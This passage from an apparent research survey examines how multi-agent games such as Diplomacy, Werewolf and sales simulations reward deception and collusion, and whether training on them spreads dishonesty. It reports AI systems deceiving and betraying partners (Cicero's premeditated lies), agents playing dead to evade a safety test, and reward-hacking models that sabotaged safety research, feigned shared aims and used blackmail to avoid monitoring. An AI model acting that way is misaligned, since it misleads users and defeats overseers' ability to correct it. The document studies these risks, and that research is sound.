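Better cooperators may also be better at working together against others. Dafoe and colleagues mention price-fixing and cooperation among criminals, and the Foundation's course says there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. In one of Concordia's settings, for example, workers decide whether to strike for higher pay, and the contest counts joining the strike as cooperation because all the workers gain if enough take part. If petrol stations joined together in the same way to charge drivers more, they would be a cartel.

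One reply is to reward only cooperation that includes everyone. Mukobi and colleagues tried to do this by making it possible for all seven powers to prosper. This works as long as everyone affected is a player. A pricing game with two sellers and no customers would reward the sellers for keeping prices high together, so its designer would have to add customers or subtract their losses from the sellers' scores. Mukobi and colleagues leave the problem of measurably distinguishing cooperation from collusion to future work.

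### Are honest agents easy to exploit?

Agents trained with honest partners may be unable to defend themselves against dishonest ones. In Welfare Diplomacy, Mukobi and colleagues introduced a player that behaved peacefully until its rivals had disarmed or three years had passed, then invaded them, and finally disarmed to collect points. One such player could exploit the rest, which kept treating its intentions as peaceful long after the attacks began and did little to punish it.

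The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on combined points had the same weakness. They averaged 49.9 points with each other but 17.5 against selfish agents, which scored 50.6. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends agents that give some weight to others' interests as long as nobody is exploiting them, and resist exploitation without escalating conflict.

Piche and colleagues tried to train this kind of reciprocity with a method called Advantage Alignment. As in the Werewolf training, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage in round $t$, written $A^1_t$. Their method replaces this with

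$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage. The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with $\gamma$ giving more weight to recent ones, and $\beta$ sets how much the extra term counts. If the agent has been doing well, training strengthens actions that also help its partner. If it has been doing badly, training weakens them. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and to stop cooperating with a partner that takes advantage of it.

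Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against selfish agents, which got 30.0. They gave up some of the benefits of full cooperation for much better protection. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against one of them, it learned to cooperate because it couldn't score higher by cheating.

This is a good answer to the worry about exploitation, at least in two-player games, but the method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text.

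## Can the incentive to deceive be measured?

Before anyone can fix a game that rewards deception, or keep it out of training, they need to know how much deception pays in it. A designer can often estimate this before any model plays, by studying the rules and working out which behaviour would score best. Economists have long analysed auctions and markets in this way. In a game that rewards lying, the rules usually have several of these features:

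- private information, which gives a player something to lie about;
- conflicting goals, so that one player benefits from another's mistake;
- messages that nobody can verify;
- a low chance that the others will detect a lie;
- no repeat play, so that a liar never meets the same partners again.

Private information can include a player's intentions as well as facts about the game. Diplomacy has no hidden pieces, but the players choose their orders in secret, so each can lie about its next move.

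Economists call unverifiable messages of this kind "cheap talk". According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of how AI agents learn to communicate, cheap talk costs the sender nothing, doesn't commit the sender to anything, and has no built-in link to the sender's later actions. Chat between AI players nearly always fits this description. A designer could change that by charging for messages, enforcing promises or letting players show proof.

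Detection also matters when the deceived party awards the score. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) considers an agent whose evaluators see only part of what it did. The agent's work deserves an average score of $J$, but the evaluators award $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the agent can raise $J_{\text{obs}}$ in ways that don't reflect $J$, it has a "deceptive advantage", a term from earlier work by Lang and colleagues. A bargaining game could create this advantage if its judge read only the players' closing summaries.

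A checklist like this would flag almost every negotiation game, including many harmless ones. To tell the harmless games from the harmful ones, a reviewer needs to know how much a player gains by lying.

### Two gains

Let $U(\pi, P)$ be the average score of an agent that follows strategy $\pi$ against a partner pool $P$, which is the set of other players, human or AI, that it meets. The gain from deception is

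$$G_D = \max_{\text{any } \pi} U(\pi, P) - \max_{\text{honest } \pi} U(\pi, P)$$

This is the best score an agent can reach when free to deceive, minus the best it can reach when held to honesty, against the same partners. The gain from cooperation is

$$G_C = \max_{\text{honest } \pi} U(\pi, P) - \max_{\text{honest, silent } \pi} U(\pi, P)$$

This is the best score an honest agent can reach when it can communicate and make agreements, minus the best it can reach without them. Neither gain can be negative, because an agent that is able to lie, communicate or make agreements can choose not to.

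In an example with invented numbers, a seller has an item that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the seller knows which. The seller earns 4 from a sale. The buyer gains 6 from a good item and loses 8 on a bad one. If the seller can't send messages, the buyer's average payoff from buying is (6 − 8)/2 = −1, so the buyer doesn't buy and the seller earns nothing.

Now suppose the seller describes the item to a buyer who believes every description. An honest seller sells only the good items and averages 2. A liar calls every item good, sells them all and averages 4. The gain from deception is 4 − 2 = 2, and the gain from cooperation is 2 − 0 = 2. The buyer averages 3 with the honest seller and −1 with the liar.

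Suppose an inspector catches lies about bad items with probability $q$ and fines the seller $F$ for each lie caught. Half the items are bad, so a liar pays $qF/2$ on average, and the gain from deception falls to $2 - qF/2$. The gain reaches zero at $qF = 4$, when the expected fine for a lie equals what the seller makes on the false sale. A 10% chance of a fine of 40 would be enough. Larger fines leave the gain at zero, because the seller then does best by being honest.

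The buyers matter as much as the inspector. If only a share $t$ of buyers are trusting and the rest never buy, an honest seller averages $2t$ and a liar averages $4t$ before fines, so both gains shrink to $2t$, and they fall to zero if no buyer believes messages.

| Market | Honest seller | Liar | Gain from deception | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers trusting, no fines | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
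| All buyers trusting, $qF = 2$ | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All buyers trusting, $qF = 4$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half the buyers trusting, no fines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No buyers trusting, no fines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who looked only at the gain from deception would rate the market with no trust as highly as the one with adequate fines, because lying earns no more than honesty in either. But honesty is profitable only in the market with fines.

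The incentive to deceive depends on the model's partners as well as the game's rules. The game's developer sets the rules, but whoever trains a model on it chooses the partners. In a selling game, the same code could reward lying heavily when the buyers are copies of an obliging assistant, and not at all when they are sceptics. A reviewer would therefore have to report a separate result for each pool of partners.

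### When talk is worth believing

If the seller lies, the trusting buyers lose 1 on average. Buyers who learned from experience would stop believing the seller. Economists usually study what happens after everyone has adjusted in this way. They look for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the theory with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, that wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. The seller is in this second position, because it wants the buyer to think the item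 is good whether or not it is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the same rule that if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, every equilibrium is uninformative.

Many real cases lie between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and wants a similar but not identical decision. They found that the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band applies.

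Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and Sally wants Rayco to think her ability is 0.1 higher than it is. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because she would inflate it and Rayco would discount it, but she can credibly say whether she is above or below 0.3. Rayco then assumes her ability is the average for that group, which is 0.65 for people above 0.3 and 0.15 for people below it. If Sally's ability is 0.2, she wants Rayco to believe 0.3, and the honest answer gets her closer to that than the lie does. If she wanted to seem better by 0.25 or more, no cutoff would make her answer credible, and Rayco would ignore it.

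Rayco draws the right conclusion from Sally's vagueness, so it doesn't mislead anyone. A reviewer therefore shouldn't count every vague message as deception. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, in the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. This supports the designers who try to encourage honesty by bringing players' interests closer together.

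Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that the freedom to lie can also leave a sender worse off than if it could commit to telling the truth. The seller in the example earns nothing once buyers stop believing it but would average 2 if it could commit to honesty, so even a selfish seller might welcome an inspector.

### Talk between opponents

In a fully competitive (zero-sum) game between two players, no message can help both. Crawford explains why talk is also useless in equilibrium. If responding to a message would help the listener, it would hurt the speaker, so the speaker would not send it. Listeners therefore ignore messages, and both gains are zero. The gain from deception can still be large against a gullible listener. A reviewer should be wary of a two-player zero-sum game with a chat channel, because an agent that gains by talking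 does so at the listener's expense.

This reasoning applies only to free messages between two players. In Werewolf, the villagers help one another by talking, and in Diplomacy, two players can both gain by agreeing to attack a third. Moves can also mislead, even in games where messages can't. An earlier survey, also called *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), describes how the poker program Pluribus bluffed people into folding and how AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one place as a distraction from an attack elsewhere.

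Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that any two-player game is the sum of a fully competitive game and a fully cooperative one. If an outcome pays the players $a$ and $b$, then

$$(a, b) = \left(\frac{a-b}{2}, \frac{b-a}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{a+b}{2}, \frac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

The competitive part comes first and always adds up to zero. In the cooperative part, both players receive the same amount.

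In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. Acting alone, both choose the beach and split its customers, earning $300 and $100. If the $1 vendor moved to the airport, the two would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total, but the $1 vendor would lose $20. The move would raise the cooperative part from $200 each to $340 each, the best cooperative result. Kalai and Kalai's solution adds this to the result when both play the competitive part well, which is $100 and −$100. The vendors end up with $440 and $240, so the $3 vendor, who stays at the beach, pays the other $160.

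The same split shows where the seller is tempted to lie. Selling a good item pays the seller 4 and the buyer 6, so the cooperative part is 5 each and the competitive part moves only 1 point, in the buyer's favour. Selling a bad item pays 4 and −8. The cooperative part is then −2 each, while the competitive part gives the seller 6 at the buyer's expense. A reviewer could search a game's payoffs for outcomes like this one, which lower the total but favour one player, since an agent may need a lie to reach them. (In Deal or No Deal, Liao and colleagues' fully cooperative and fully competitive rewards each kept one part and dropped the other.)

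This is only a first check for deception. The formula applies to two-player games, and it does not account for what each player knows or whether either would believe a lie. Kalai and Kalai's solution also requires binding agreements and side payments, which many games for AI agents do not allow.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Exact calculations are infeasible in Diplomacy, where the players have at least $10^{21}$ possible combinations of moves each turn. For *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) instead ran thousands of games between different kinds of agent. They took agents that could play without communicating and gave some of them a way to agree on contracts for the next turn. Two players could agree not to attack each other in one version, and on exact moves for both sides in another. The agents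 simulated what might happen under each contract and looked for deals that benefited both players.

At first the software enforced every contract. Negotiators who agreed on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents in the same games, while those who could agree only on peace won up to 56% more often. These figures reflect a gain from cooperation, but they don't match the definition exactly because Diplomacy players compete for a single win, so part of the negotiators' advantage came from beating the silent agents.

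Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The simplest agreement-breakers forgot each contract after making it. More sophisticated ones chose the best move on the assumption that their partners would keep their promises. Agreement-breakers won almost three times as often as honest peers. If a lone agreement-breaker won exactly three times as often as each of six honest opponents, and every game had a winner, it would win a third of the games instead of a seventh.

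The honest agents in these games never responded to a broken promise, so Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal again with anyone who had broken a contract, which greatly reduced the advantage of cheating and sometimes reversed it. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

$$V_i - V_j$$

where $V_i$ is the punisher's own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ is the offender's. When most players were punishers, agents that cheated at every opportunity won less often than the punishers did.

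An agreement-breaker can still adapt to punishment. Kramár and colleagues tuned one to play against six punishers, and it learned to wait until cheating would bring a large immediate gain and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. With peace contracts, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers, and with contracts for exact moves, it won 1.0% more often. Changing the partners had nearly removed the advantage of breaking promises, even though the rules of Diplomacy stayed the same. This is good evidence that the seller example's main lesson also holds in a complicated game.

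The tuned agent had learned when cheating was safe, but it kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, so a reviewer who counted broken promises would have thought it almost perfectly honest. In games where it broke a peace contract, it first did so around turn 82 of 101 on average, and it won 53% of those games. It might have won some of them anyway, since it waited for favourable positions. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive late betrayal.

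The experiment also has limits. Punishing a cheater hurts the punisher too, so agents that went on learning might stop doing it or start cheating themselves. Kramár and colleagues describe the result as only a near-equilibrium and suggest that lasting cooperation may need repeated games or reputations. They froze the agents' underlying strategies and tuned only two thresholds for when to cheat, so a more flexible learner might have found a better way to cheat. The agents exchanged formal contracts and could not flatter, threaten or make excuses in ordinary language. Breaking a contract is also not always deception, because the simplest agreement-breakers did not make promises in order to mislead anyone and just ignored them afterwards.

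### Cicero's honesty

Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Starace and colleagues put at level 2, did negotiate in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they controlled its dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A planning program chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. A language model then wrote a message to fit those moves, and a filter tried to remove messages that contradicted them. Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents.

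This design constrained Cicero's messages much more than its moves. Cicero updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. A promise to one player could therefore match the plan when Cicero made it but not after Cicero talked to another player. Cicero chose the final move that did best against the moves it expected from the other players, with only a weak preference for staying consistent with its conversations. The planner also chose moves only for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero relied on a model that imitated human players, so any promises about those turns did not reflect moves the planner had chosen.

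Another filter blocked messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as those revealing an attack to its victim. Players in a war game have good reason to keep such plans secret. But the filter also meant that Cicero tended to send no message when telling the truth would lower its score, so the game's scoring influenced even the part of the program meant to keep it honest.

Park and colleagues found several deceptions in transcripts of Cicero's games. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. After its computers were down for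 ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That lie probably came from imitating human chat, because Cicero's planner reasoned only about moves.

These examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, and Cicero won 20. This time the human players knew a bot was playing. The researchers used software to compare the moves that players promised with the moves they made. It detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the software's detections were correct and it missed about 29% of real cases. It also couldn't recognise a false offer of a general alliance. The human players, however, judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to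 be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people.

Bakhtin and colleagues' design therefore probably made Cicero more honest than the average player, but Cicero still followed the game's incentives when an ally became worth attacking. It may not have needed to deceive anyone to win. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero and found that the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics, though they don't show what it could gain by lying to a trusting person.

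The human players' lies fit the theory well. They admitted lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero but only 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they thought it did not hold grudges. In Kramár and colleagues' experiment, the agents that broke agreements also did best against partners that never retaliated.

### Pricing a single proposal

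Cicero can also help to measure what a particular deception is worth. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used the part of the program that predicts each player's future score. Suppose Austria asks Italy for help while secretly planning to take one of Italy's territories. The researchers estimate Austria's benefit, which they call its "Edge", as

$$u_A(\hat{a}_I, a_A) - u_A(a_I, a_A)$$

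where $u_A$ is Austria's predicted score, $a_A$ is its secret plan, $\hat{a}_I$ is the move it requests from Italy, and $a_I$ is the move Italy would otherwise make. Another formula estimates how much Italy would lose if it trusted Austria and Austria broke its word.

Wongkamjan and colleagues combined these estimates with the text of each message to build a lie detector. In tests on messages between human players, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, compared with about 15% for a method that relied on a language model. A reviewer could adapt the approach by averaging Edge over many positions to see how often a player in a game could gain by deceiving another.

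But Edge measures the value of persuading someone, and an honest player can also benefit from persuasion. Persuading a trusting buyer is worth 4 to the seller whether the item is good or bad. To find the gain from deception, a reviewer would have to subtract the value of the best honest proposal. The method also needs a program that predicts scores accurately, and a newly released game is unlikely to have one.

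### What the analysis misses

A game can have several equilibria, and its payoffs may not determine which one the players reach. Every cheap-talk game, even one in which the speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages are meaningless and the listener ignores them. Crawford explains that economists' usual methods of ruling out implausible equilibria don't help here, because they rely on differences in payoffs, and the choice of a cheap-talk message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff.

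Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language start from a statement's literal meaning, rather than treating it as babble, and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less and question each other less than game theory predicts. Language models learn from human writing, so they may begin with similar habits. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted a false claim about the rules of rock, paper, scissors, which an analyst who assumed perfectly sceptical partners would not have expected.

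Analysts can also overestimate what a model will learn. The later survey *AI Deception*, by Chen, Fang and colleagues, argues that deception requires an incentive, enough capability to carry it out, and circumstances that trigger it. A weak learner may never find a lie that would increase its reward. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a language model with a conflict of interest deceived in 51% of cases before any further training. After training that rewarded it for business results or graded its deception directly, the estimated rate was at most 8 percentage points higher, which could have been chance. The amount of training and how often the model received a reward may both have affected the result, so a longer run might have ended differently.

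Other agents find tactics that nobody anticipated. Park and colleagues describe agents that learned to play dead to evade a safety test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants. An analyst who examined only what the agents could say to each other would probably have missed this tactic.

The definition of the gain from deception holds the partners fixed, which can also hide a benefit of deceiving. Suppose a poker player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and can bet 1 to win a pot of 1. In equilibrium, the player bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, and the opponent calls half of the bets. A bluff then wins 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, so it averages zero, the same as giving up, and the measured gain from deception is zero. But if the player never bluffed, an opponent who noticed would fold whenever the player bet, and the player's average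 winnings would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. To detect this benefit, a reviewer needs some partners that keep learning.

### Training test agents

Before releasing a game, its developer could take the practical step of training agents to look for profitable lies. The developer would choose several partner pools, such as trusting partners, sceptics, punishers and partners that keep learning. Against each pool, it would train one small agent that is free to deceive, one under an honesty constraint and one that cannot send messages. Subtracting the honest agent's score from the free agent's gives an estimate of the gain from deception, and subtracting the silent agent's score from the honest agent's gives an estimate of the gain from cooperation. In the market with trusting buyers and no fines, well-trained free, honest and silent agents would score 4, 2 and 0, so both gains would be 2. The developer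 should repeat each run several times, because training can produce different agents from the same settings.

The honesty constraint is the difficult part. Game software usually has access to the facts, so it can block a false claim about a player's role and hold a player to a promised move. Cicero's design shows why the constraint must cover moves as well as messages. Misleading truths are harder to block, and if the supposedly honest agent can still use them, the test will underestimate the gain from deception. The error could be large in a game like Among Us, where Milkowski and Weninger found that most deceptive remarks were evasive, not false. One possible solution is to reverse the bonus in Aitchison and colleagues' hidden-role game, so that it penalises any message or move that makes an observer's beliefs less accurate.

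Poor training can make the estimate too low, if the free agent never discovers a useful lie, or too high, if the honest agent plays badly. Testing a scripted liar is an easy extra check. Kramár and colleagues' simplest agreement-breaker needed no new training, only an instruction to ignore its contracts, and it still beat its honest peers. If a scripted liar outscores a well-trained honest agent, lying clearly raises scores against those partners. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that lying is no help, because a more capable model might tell the same lie more convincingly. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test as models improve.

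## Does deception learned in one environment carry over?

A game that rewards lying is a much bigger problem if models that learn to lie in it also lie to their users. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso expect deception learned in Among Us not to carry over to other settings, but they support this with an argument rather than a result.

Training could have three different effects, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others. A model might become more deceptive only at the task it practised, such as writing sales pitches. It might also become more deceptive at similar tasks, for example at one hidden-role game after training on another. Or it might develop broad misalignment, misbehaving in settings unrelated to its training, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored.

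### Selling to a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deception within a trained task. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and picked a favourite. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. In the other two tasks, voters judged statements written for real congressional candidates, and social media users judged posts about real news articles.

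The instructions told the models to be truthful, but the audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the source. This resembles a market where every buyer is trusting and nobody fines liars. After training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for problems in messages about products, candidates and articles that the models had not trained on. These are the results for text feedback:

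| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

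Nine of the ten rates rose. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, but only by 3.1 percentage points. Llama's rate of social media disinformation was the one that fell, by 28.9%, even though the simulated users came to prefer its posts. Some of the other increases involve very few messages. Across 1,024 test products, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13.

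The link between success and deception is also looser than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from Qwen. When El and Zou trained Qwen without text feedback, its misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% while its sales barely changed. They also repeated the experiment using an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

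The trained Llama's persuasive skill carried over from simulated customers to real people, who preferred its pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The false claims can't explain much of that preference, because the checker found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. El and Zou did not test the models on unrelated tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained to sell would also lie in other situations, such as when asked about its own mistakes.

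### When winning is too vague a lesson

A model may not learn to deceive even when deception would help it win. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on six games, including Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler. In each game, one player learned while fixed models controlled the others. The learner took roles on both sides and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

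Training on this reward did not reliably improve play. In Werewolf, the learner's average reward reached about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in a shorter version called One Night Werewolf it ended roughly where it began. A win depends on dozens of remarks and votes, some of them other players' mistakes, so it is hard to tell from the final result which remark helped. The clearest exception was Avalon's Assassin, who can win at the end by guessing which opponent is Merlin, so a single decision determines much of the reward. The trained Assassin learned to say very little during the game and save its effort for the guess.

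More specific rewards worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. It chose an innocent player to blame and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48% with DeepSeek-7B and by 16.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 4% to 6% with three other models. Rewards for working out hidden roles also helped. When the researchers trained a whole team of villagers to read and influence the other players, the team's win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%.

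Jiang and colleagues' wolves did improve with a reward based on the final result, but the researchers had first trained their model on transcripts of expert games, and they filtered out poor remarks. Win-or-lose rewards can therefore work, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues' paper also looks unfinished in places. One training curve is a placeholder for an incomplete run, and a language model may have supplied some of the ratings credited to people. Still, the main contrast appears across several models. A game that rewards only winning may teach less deception than its rules suggest, while one that rewards each successful misdirection is likely to teach more.

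### From one task to similar ones

He and colleagues found that skill at these games carries over to some extent to social games their model had not practised. The villagers trained by Zhang and colleagues won between 72% and 96% of games against wolves played by nine other models. But a win rate doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at reasoning, and the villagers' job was to find liars. Zhang and colleagues tested them only inside the games, and they point out that success against other models doesn't establish success against people.

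Models don't seem to have a single, general level of deceptiveness, which is one reason to doubt that deception learned in one environment would spread easily to others. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in six environments without training them. The models bargained over tokens, argued false claims before a jury, shared a village fund, sold products, rated job candidates and sorted a user's email. For each of the first five environments, they ranked the models by how manipulative they were, then compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relationship. For example, the most manipulative model in the jury debates was the least manipulative in sales.

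The factor that most affected manipulation also differed between environments. In bargaining, it was the size of the penalty for lying. In sales, it was whether the product had defects that an honest seller would have to admit. In the village, it was whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation.

This is good evidence against judging a model by one deception test, but weaker evidence against transfer. With only six models, each correlation is very uncertain. The debate score also measures something different from the sales score: how far a model moved the jurors' beliefs, which partly reflects skill, rather than how many misleading answers it gave. And training could make every model more deceptive without changing the correlations, for example if a game added five percentage points to each model's deception rate in every environment.

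### From bad code to broad misalignment

The strongest evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly comes from outside games. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice makes them less honest. It used a test called MASK, in which a model answers a factual question twice, once when asked plainly and once in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. A model that changes its answer under pressure counts as dishonest. On one part of the test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 for honesty after training on sound medical advice and 38.0 after training on bad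 advice.

Hu and colleagues then mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data. With 1% bad examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% from its original level, while Llama's fell by only 8%. On a second test, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, Llama showed no steady trend. Its deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The 1% result is therefore a reason for caution about one small model, not evidence of a general threshold. We also can't infer from it what would happen if 1% of the data were Werewolf transcripts, where the lies are part of an assigned role and don't harm the person asking for help.

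Both of these experiments trained models to imitate bad examples. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, in coding environments like those the company uses to train its products. The environments allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. This is closer to what a deception game might do, because the models learned to cheat by being rewarded for it and nobody gave them examples of sabotage.

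Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. After 24 rounds of training, the models that learned to cheat used such tricks almost every time.

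The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, an AI trading assistant could gain more influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also tested the models in a wide range of other scenarios. Overall, only the models that had learned to cheat behaved worse. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a repaired version of the environment, where the tricks didn't work, and this did not cause the same harm.

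### Why permission can change what a model learns

Jose and Stastny also tested inoculation prompting, telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on the later tests as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this method the most reliable of those they tried.

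The cheating and the reward for it were much the same with or without the extra sentence, so the difference must come largely from what the cheating meant in context. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes probably learns to act like an untrustworthy assistant in general, while a model that cheats with permission can go on acting like an obedient one. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that training determines a model's actions more than its motives. A reward can be based on whether the tests passed, but several motives could have led the model to pass them.

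If this is right, the wording of a game matters as well as its scoring. Werewolf's rules tell a wolf to hide its role, which works a little like an inoculation prompt. El and Zou did nearly the opposite when they told their models to be truthful and then trained them on whatever the audience liked, even if it was false. A model might therefore learn a worse general lesson from the sales task than from Werewolf, although Werewolf involves far more lying. None of these studies tested that comparison.

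How the model receives the permission also matters. Jose and Stastny created roughly 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained the model on these documents, then on the coding problems without an inoculation prompt. The model seemed to accept the message. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating.

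Yet it became more misaligned after learning to cheat than a model that had never seen the documents. On an overall misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs scoring highest would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an old one, such as the one between cheating and being untrustworthy. When they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously connected with it, models that later learned to cheat adopted those views.

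A model that says the right things about a game may therefore still learn the wrong lesson from it. Inoculation prompting isn't certain to work either. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit. The prompt can also make a model learn the unwanted behaviour faster, and a developer who downloads a game can delete the sentence that grants permission.

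A model that passes general tests may still deceive in some situations. The essay *RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever character earns the reward in a given context. A model could then be honest in ordinary conversation but deceptive in tasks that resemble its training. The essay offers no new experiments, but it gives a good reason to test models in settings similar to the game as well as in ordinary ones.

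### Honesty can spread too

Good behaviour can also carry over. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction. The training used realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education. The researchers then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks, and the models did better on over 80% of them than models given the same amount of other training. According to OpenAI, the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

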